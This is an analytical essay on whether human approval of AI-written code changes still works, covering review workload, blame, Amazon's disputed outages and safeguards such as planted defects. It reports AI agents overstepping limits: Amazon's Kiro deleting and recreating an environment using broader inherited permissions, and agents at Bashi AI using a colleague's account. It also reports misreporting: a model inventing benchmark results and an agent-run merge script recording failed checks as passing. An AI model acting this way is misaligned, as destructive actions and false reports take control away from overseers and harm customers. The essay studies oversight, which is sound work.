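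Once a reviewer had started, the review took about 59% longer. Some of that time may pass while the reviewer does something else or the author revises the change, so reviewers did not necessarily read 59% more closely. Chen and Stratton also estimate that review work rose by 43%, while coding work fell by 23%. Because the number of changes and lines also grew, review work rose by about 6% per change and stayed the same per line. The typical firm therefore seems to have kept its reading pace steady by moving effort from writing code to reviewing it. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

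Two days before publishing this summary, Woodruff argued that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it with little scrutiny. Woodruff withdrew that claim because of the paper, but cautioned that firms that pay for an analytics service may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are not a count of outages. The estimates are also not settled. In the August version, Chen and Stratton put the growth at 23% for changes and 30% for lines.

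Firms can't add review time indefinitely. At Meta's rate of growth, the approver in the example would need nearly two hours a day after one year and nearly six after two years. According to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, which is less than three hours in a 40-hour week.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 38% said reviews had become slower since AI tools arrived, and 25% said reviews had become faster. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies conclude that people can't keep up. But Chen and Stratton found longer waits in companies' own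 records, which makes the reports of slower reviews easier to believe.

### What the approver understands

More time won't help an approver who can't judge what they read. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do.

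An approver who is short of time could read the riskiest changes closely and skip the rest, but more than two thirds of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. If the approver in the example reads a randomly chosen third of the lines at the original pace and approves the rest unread, they miss more defects than if they skim everything, about 77% compared with 68%.

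Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this quickly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, so a new employee probably has to learn a system before they can usefully approve changes to it. There may also be fewer people who know the code in future. Engineers used to learn a system by writing it, and some developers Dorner and colleagues surveyed worried that they will get less of this experience as AI writes more of the code. Even an approver who knows the code well may not know how the bank treats duplicate payment requests.

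### Whether the approver can refuse

An approver can formally refuse any change, but a refusal delays a colleague, lengthens the queue and may annoy a manager who wants more from the company's agents. The pressure to approve will probably grow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, reports that successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. This fits the idea that the remaining human work, including review, limits how fast software is released.

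Chen and Stratton have also simulated the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Those figures give managers a strong reason to hurry approvers. Smaller changes and better tests would shorten approval times, but so would careless approval, and Woodruff warns that managers can't tell the two apart on a dashboard.

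Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, the company's coding agent, and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Approvers could still refuse a change, but one who often refused Kiro's work would make the goal harder to reach.

### Who takes the blame

Fear of blame could give approvers a reason to use their power, but blame often falls on people who had little power to begin with. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues this from an analysis of several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the responsibility for an accident, which protects the technological system. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*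 (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom US regulations and courts hold responsible even when automation leaves them only partly in control.

An approver who has time, understands the change and can refuse it has real control, so it's fair to hold them partly responsible if they let a defect through. With only five seconds per line, an approver is closer to the operator Elish describes, who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

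Two disputed episodes at Amazon show where blame falls in practice. In December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, failed in one region, in mainland China. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

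Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the failure to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also called the event extremely limited and said no customers had asked about it.

Two reports give different reasons why the deletion went ahead without a second person's approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS did not require peer review for the agent's changes at the time. According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, significant changes normally needed approval from several people, but Kiro did not trigger this requirement because it had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended.

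The blame therefore fell on whoever had set the permissions. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool, which it also sells to customers. This partly resembles a moral crumple zone, but the engineers had more control than Elish's term implies, because people decide what an agent has permission to do. But Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the process was at fault as well as the user. An approver would probably have helped here, because a plan to delete a working environment takes seconds to read and is obviously worth questioning.

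In the second episode, in March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

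The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies having introduced any such rule. The senior sign-off is therefore not well established, unlike Amazon's mandatory peer review after the December outage. An engineer at another company told Chen and Stratton that the company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

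Amazon again named an engineer's error as the cause, but added that its systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. Amazon did not mention an approver in its statement. To catch the error, an approver would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date, which is much harder to notice than a deletion.

In both episodes Amazon pointed to the person using the tool. The LeadDev survey suggests that others would do the same. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and only 14% chose the person who approved it.

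When a change goes wrong, mandatory approval may let a company shift some of the blame to the person who approved it. But Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human approval becomes unreliable when people have to give it repeatedly. If so, a company that asks for hundreds of approvals shares responsibility for the one that goes wrong.

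### Whether blame makes approvers careful or defensive

An approver can avoid blame by reading more carefully or by refusing more changes. Let q be the chance, in the approver's judgement, that a change still has a defect after they have read it. Approving the change costs them q × B on average, where B is again their loss if a defect reaches production. Refusing it costs them (1 − q) × D, where D is what they lose by holding up a good change, such as a colleague's goodwill. They refuse if

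q × B > (1 − q) × D

Suppose B is 100 and D is 5. The approver then refuses any change with more than about a 4.8% chance of a defect. If the company punishes failures more severely and B rises to 400, the limit falls to about 1.2%.

In the time example, 3% of the changes the approver receives are defective. At the original pace they find 70% of the defects, so a change in which they find nothing has a 0.9% chance of being defective, and they can approve it under either limit. If they have to skim, they find only 32% of the defects, and the chance rises to 2.1%. They can still approve the change under the lenient limit, but under the strict one they refuse it or ask for another signature, even though it looks fine. Heavier blame makes approvers more careful if they have the time and knowledge to settle their doubts by reading more closely, and defensive if they don't.

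The evidence for either response is indirect. At the bank Berg studied, people blamed high default rates on the risk managers, whose approval cut defaults by more than half. This suggests checkers who expect blame can be effective, though a low default rate doesn't show how many good borrowers they turned away. Chen and Stratton's results fit either response. Careful approvers would find more defects and leave more comments, but defensive ones would also ask more questions and take longer to approve. To tell the two responses apart, researchers would need to know how many of the changes approvers sent back were defective.

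Most companies can't tell either. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said it tracks no review metrics. Approvers at such companies probably get little blame for ordinary defects and a lot after a serious outage. That gives them a reason to be wary of changes that look dramatic, but not a reason to look for the subtle mistakes that cause most routine problems.

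### The case for a named person

Many developers still want a person to answer for every change, because an agent can't be held to account. It can't lose its job, compensate a customer or feel ashamed in front of colleagues. Some of Dorner and colleagues' respondents expected human review of AI-written code to remain necessary, partly to protect companies from lawsuits. The developers Houck describes want AI to point out risky changes, but not to merge them or take final accountability. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process in which agents do much of the reviewing, but it keeps people at the main decision points to preserve accountability.

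This is a good argument about what should happen after a failure. Somebody has to restore the service, explain the mistake to customers and make sure the team learns from it. If people know in advance who that will be, they may also take more care. But signing off on a change doesn't give the approver the time or knowledge to find a defect. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, says that mandatory human review of AI-written code creates only an "appearance of assurance". That is too sweeping, since an approver could probably have stopped the deletion at AWS, but it fairly describes an approval given after eight minutes with a hundred lines of unfamiliar code.

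The person accountable for a change also doesn't have to be its approver. The operator chooses the task and the agent's permissions, and managers decide how many changes each approver has to read. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to stress the outcome of their work over the tools they use, as Terkowitz (2026) explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. An engineer judged by outcomes can't easily excuse a failure by saying that the agent wrote the code. If a company blames only the approver, the operator loses less from a failure and has less reason to check the agent's work before submitting it.

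## Arrangements that keep both sides careful

Seven arrangements can keep authors and approvers careful by making careful work easier, giving each of them more to lose, or changing what each can see of the other's effort. Most of the evidence for these arrangements comes from pilots, nurses and nuclear operators, or from developers' opinions, and hardly any of it measures how many software defects reach users.

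### Giving each person something of their own to answer for

If two people are both responsible for a whole change, each can hope the other has checked it. A team can instead make the author responsible for the tests, and the approver responsible for whether the change is safe given facts outside the code, such as how a bank handles repeated payment requests. When an agent writes the change, its operator is responsible for the tests. After a failure, the team can then tell whose job it was to prevent it, so each person has more to lose by neglecting their part.

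Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people working with an automated aid overlooked fewer problems that the aid had missed, and followed the aid less often when it was wrong, if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who had to identify enemies in a simulation. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

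Professionals may respond less to accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, says that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Its duration matters for an approver who signs off changes every day for years.

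Separate duties can also leave gaps. Suppose the author and the approver each miss 30% of the defects they look for. If each looks for a different half of the defects, 30 in 100 get through. If both look for all of them but are less careful and each miss half, 25 in 100 get through. Separation does better only if sharing the work makes each of them miss more than about 55%. It therefore seems wiser to have both read the whole change, and to make each answerable for a different part of the result.

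### Forming a view before seeing the author's

An approver can read the request for a change and write down what could go wrong before opening the author's description and test results. The author's explanation then has less chance to influence the review, though the review is not fully blinded because the approver still has to read the edit.

The nuclear industry separates the operator from the verifier more strictly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) warns that someone who watches an operator read the procedure, check a label and turn a valve will naturally assume the operator got it right. The verifier should therefore come later, and walk through the procedure and check the label alone.

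When a mistake would do its damage at once, the operator and the verifier each identify the component separately, then agree on the action before the operator performs it. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight* describes peer-checking, a less formal version in which a trusted colleague checks at the same time and place, in addition to the performer's own check. Similarly, before running a migration script on a live database, two engineers could separately work out how many records it should delete and investigate any difference between their answers.

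The Department of Energy cites industry experience that verification reduces unplanned shutdowns and other mishaps, but gives no figures. Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence: neither inspector in Cymek's blinded experiment reduced their effort. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) also cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which people relied less on a computer's wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. If writing down risks first reduced dependence from high to low on Swain and Guttmann's scale, about half as many defects would get past both people in the earlier example.

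But people in such experiments prefer designs that don't make them decide first. Busy approvers would probably skip this step, much as nurses rarely made independent checks. A review tool could hide the description of the change until the approver has written something, though a hurried approver could write "looks risky" every time.

An approver who judges a change correctly may still not act on that judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Sending a change back should therefore be at least as easy as approving it.

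### Proof of testing, and a list of the gaps

A team can require the author or operator to attach the test output, say what data the tests used, and list what nobody has tested. The approver can then see the author's effort instead of guessing at it. The author also has more to lose, because a false statement about testing looks worse than an honest oversight.

The approver has to send back any change that arrives without proof that it works. If the approver runs the missing tests instead, the author has a reason to skip them next time, as in Varian's model.

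Developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues considered AI-written changes worth reviewing when they came with a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, and evidence beyond passing automated tests. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey also favoured more context about the author's intent. Neither survey measured whether such evidence reduces defects.

The list of gaps may be more useful than the proof because it shows second checkers where to look. A long record of passing tests can make an author look faultless, and second checkers tend to relax when that happens. However, the list won't reveal gaps the author doesn't know about, and authors may copy the same harmless admission into every change.

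The proof an agent offers may be false. DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes invented benchmark results, so the evidence should come from a system that the agent cannot write to. At Bashi AI, a merge script run by an agent recorded failed checks as passing. Manji found such cases by checking GitHub's records to see whether another account had approved the exact version that was merged, and whether the required test had passed on that version before the merge. Of 332 merges made after the team adopted its approval rule, 24 failed this check, some of them in branches that the rule did not cover. Checking the company's whole history of 786 merges took about a thousand automated requests, few enough to repeat the check regularly.

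### A second person for every agent's change

Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, can open a pull request from its own account. The operator who asked for the work then appears to be someone other than the author and, without a rule against it, could approve the change alone. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* stated in September 2026 that the operator's approval does not count towards the required number of approvals, so another reviewer must approve the change.

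The rule brings in somebody who did not write the instructions and may question them, but it doesn't give that person more time or reason to check the work. It also doesn't always require a second person. Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot's AI review count as a required approval and choose which files this applies to, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default. Where it is on and one approval is enough, an operator who submits an agent's work under their own name may not need a second person to approve it.

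Projects that don't require approval from a third party often have only one person involved in a change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that opened a change also merged it in 77.5% of agents' merged changes, compared with 57.6% of people's. The paper recommends that projects add this requirement.

Requiring someone else's approval can delay useful changes, as *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows for fixes meant to make software faster. Once somebody else had approved them, projects accepted 95% of agents' changes and 96% of people's. Without approval, they accepted only 12% of agents' changes but 61% of people's, and people often merged their own. In the project crewAI, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, a colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven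 minutes after that. A useful fix from an agent may wait because nobody feels responsible for it.

The rule also fails if agents can use a colleague's account, as they could at Bashi AI. Manji recommends keeping agents' credentials away from the controls meant to restrain those agents, and recording who made a decision separately from which account submitted it.

### A named person who vouches for the code

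Many open-source projects accept AI-written code only if a person takes responsibility for it. The Linux kernel's guidance forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code. A person has to add that line, review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for the contribution. This gives the agent's operator more at stake, because they can no longer excuse a problem by blaming the AI.

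Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which projects that adopted explicit policies later had more disclosure and richer discussion in review. However, projects that write policies may already pay closer attention to contributions, so the policies may not have caused these results.

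Signing takes no effort. Hospital staff sometimes sign for double checks they have barely done, and an operator can vouch for code just as easily. The threat of losing one's reputation works best on people who expect to contribute again, and many open-source contributors take part only once. A project can make the rule more effective by asking the person who signed to explain a choice in the code and declining the change if they can't. Asking takes a maintainer a minute, while an operator who has not read the code needs much longer to prepare an answer.

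### Planted defects

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. A screener who flags the weapon is told immediately that it wasn't real, and the machine records any miss. A software team could likewise plant known defects in some of the changes it sends to approvers, so that they have defects to find and know their misses will be recorded.

In the model with logarithmic costs, an approver who tolerates a 2% risk stops reading the work of an agent whose defect rate is 1%. Suppose the team plants defects in another 4% of changes, and missing a planted defect harms the approver as much as missing a real one. The approver now faces a defect rate of 5% and reads carefully enough to miss only 40% of defects. The chance that a change is approved with a real defect falls from 1% to 0.4%. This takes about 1.8 units of effort per change, so it is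 worthwhile only if a missed real defect does more than about 300 units of harm to everyone together, or three times the harm it does to the approver.

Planting defects also addresses the tendency to miss rare targets, which effort alone may not cure. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, such as knives, in images. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare again. Practice may help approvers less, because subtle defects in programs resemble each other much less than knives do.

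Planted defects would also let a team measure how well its reviews catch defects, which few teams know. If approvers catch 35 of 50 planted defects, their true detection rate probably lies between about 57% and 83%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish careful reading from skimming.

A defect planted to test approvers could go live, so the release system must block the change whatever the approver decides. Keeping the tests secret is also risky. In 2021 a Linux kernel maintainer banned contributions from the University of Minnesota in a dispute over researchers who had submitted deliberately flawed patches to test the kernel's reviewers. A team should at least tell approvers that some defects are planted, even if it doesn't say where. If an agent invents the defects, approvers may learn to recognise the kinds it produces most often but still miss the mistakes agents make by accident.

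### Human approval for risky changes only

A team that lets low-risk changes through without human review gives approvers more time for the rest. In the earlier example based on Meta's growth, after a year an approver had to skim everything and missed 68% of defects. If they read only the riskiest third of the lines, they could return to their original pace and miss 30% of the defects there, plus all the defects in the other two thirds. They would miss fewer defects overall as long as the riskiest third contained more than about 46% of them. If it contained 80%, they would miss 44% overall.

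The Department of Energy's guide applies a similar idea to valves and switches. A component may not need a second check if its position would not affect the system, or if an operator would know immediately that it was wrong. The guide adds that an indicator light showing a valve's position is not enough reason to skip checking the valve. A passing test run seems a similarly weak reason to skip checking a software change. Zhao and colleagues also advise hospitals to reserve double checks for higher-risk situations and to provide the staff to do them properly.

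*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) proposes that the amount of review should depend on how much damage a change could do, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. By that standard, the payment change deserves a careful reading even though it is one line long.

The best-known evidence against universal sign-off comes from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. Its 2019 survey report found that organisations were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if they required approval from a change board or senior manager outside the team. It found no evidence that this more formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. But companies may add such boards because they have had failures, which would hide a benefit. DORA's findings also concern approvers outside the team, and it recommends review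 by colleagues instead, so the findings don't support dropping review altogether.

Sorting changes by risk is the hard part, as the LeadDev survey suggested. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, designed with developers, that marks the risk of each file and line. Of 43 developers who saw an animated prototype, 63% expected it to reduce their effort. The researchers did not test whether it marked the right lines.

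Authors also have a reason to make changes look safe, as the loan officers did with their clients. A rule based on which files a change touches is harder to game than one based on the author's assessment, but it will miss a harmless-looking settings change that brings down a service. A company could still send a random tenth of the exempt changes to an approver to see how many risky changes the rule lets through.

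### One payment change under two arrangements

In the earlier example, an agent raises the number of payment retries from one to three. Under the first arrangement, the operator forwards the agent's work and any colleague may approve it. The agent has tested the change against a simulated bank that discards duplicate requests, and its description reads "Safe to retry; all tests pass." The approver reads the description and the one edited line, sees that the tests passed, and approves the change after two minutes. The real bank doesn't discard duplicates, so some customers pay twice.

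In the second arrangement, the approver first sees only the operator's request and has to name one way it could go wrong. Anyone who has worked on payments would readily say that a customer could pay twice. The operator has to list what nobody has tested, and writes that the tests used a simulated bank. The approver now knows to ask about a double payment and why the tests don't rule it out, and sends the change back. The operator tries a repeated request in the bank's own test environment and finds the second charge.

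The second arrangement can still fail. The operator might leave the list to the agent, which has no evidence that its simulated bank is wrong, and the approver might be new to payments. It also takes longer. If it adds 20 minutes per change and lowers the remaining risk of a defect from 2% to 1%, a team spends about 33 hours for each defect it prevents. That is worthwhile for a service that handles money, but not for corrections to a help page.

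### The dispute over ending human review

Some developers would drop human approval instead of repairing it. In February 2026 StrongDM, which makes security software, published the rules of its "software factory". The main rule, in McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, describes a way of working in which nobody even looks at the code.

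People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do and which scenarios it must handle. Agents then write the code and test it against those scenarios until it works. According to StrongDM, the tests run on replicas of outside services such as Slack. Testing this way could be a more independent check than tests an agent writes for itself, provided the agent doesn't also write the scenarios. But a replica of the bank would expose the duplicate payments only if whoever built it knew how the real bank behaves.

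In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that requiring people to review agents' code creates a growing queue that they can clear only by approving what looks right. Monperrus proposes that another agent review the code instead, with people stepping in when the reviewing agent is unsure or the risk is high. Human approval would remain for unusual design choices and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. This proposal is closer to reserving human approval for risky changes than to StrongDM's rule.

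The best reason for ending routine human review is that it already misses many problems. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, had AI agents audit about 500 changes that one team had merged in six weeks. The agents derived 57 checks from the team's past review comments and found about 700 places where the changes failed them. Neither human nor AI reviewers had mentioned 71% of these. The missed problems did little visible harm. Of the 345 that Cate could trace, 20 were on lines that a later fix touched, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code.

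The audit covered only one team, allowed at most 42 days for a bug to appear, and did not measure whether working code was hard to maintain. Human reviewers raised 43% of the issues that called for judgement, such as how the code handles simultaneous requests, but only 5% of those that a simple automatic check could have caught. The audit therefore supports automating mechanical checks more strongly than it supports removing human reviewers.

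Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies on benchmarks in which agents repair known problems in real software. Agents have become very good at this, but a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. Monperrus accepts that an agent may overlook the kinds of mistakes its own model makes, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. That would help with some shared errors, but not if all the models read the same outdated document about the bank. StrongDM and Monperrus both still need a comparison of how many defects reach users with and without human review.

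Those who want a person to approve every change can reply that nobody knows in advance which changes are dangerous. The migration script in the earlier example was a dozen lines long and passed its tests. A person may also know things that no agent has read, and can be held responsible for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's approach overturns the way we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

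This side lacks evidence that a hurried approval prevents many problems. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams used more AI, the share of changes merged without any review rose by 31% and incidents per change rose by 243%. The missing reviews alone can't explain such a large rise in incidents, and Faros did not test whether reviewing those changes would have prevented it. The operator could also bear responsibility instead of the approver.

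On this evidence, StrongDM's rule is a poor choice for software that protects other systems, and it is hard to justify having a person read every routine change where approvers have only seconds per line. A company could test the cases in between by randomly assigning its low-risk changes to either a person or an independent agent for review and counting later failures. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 changes in each group. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day, so the largest developers could gather enough changes in a day, though they would have to wait months for failures to appear.
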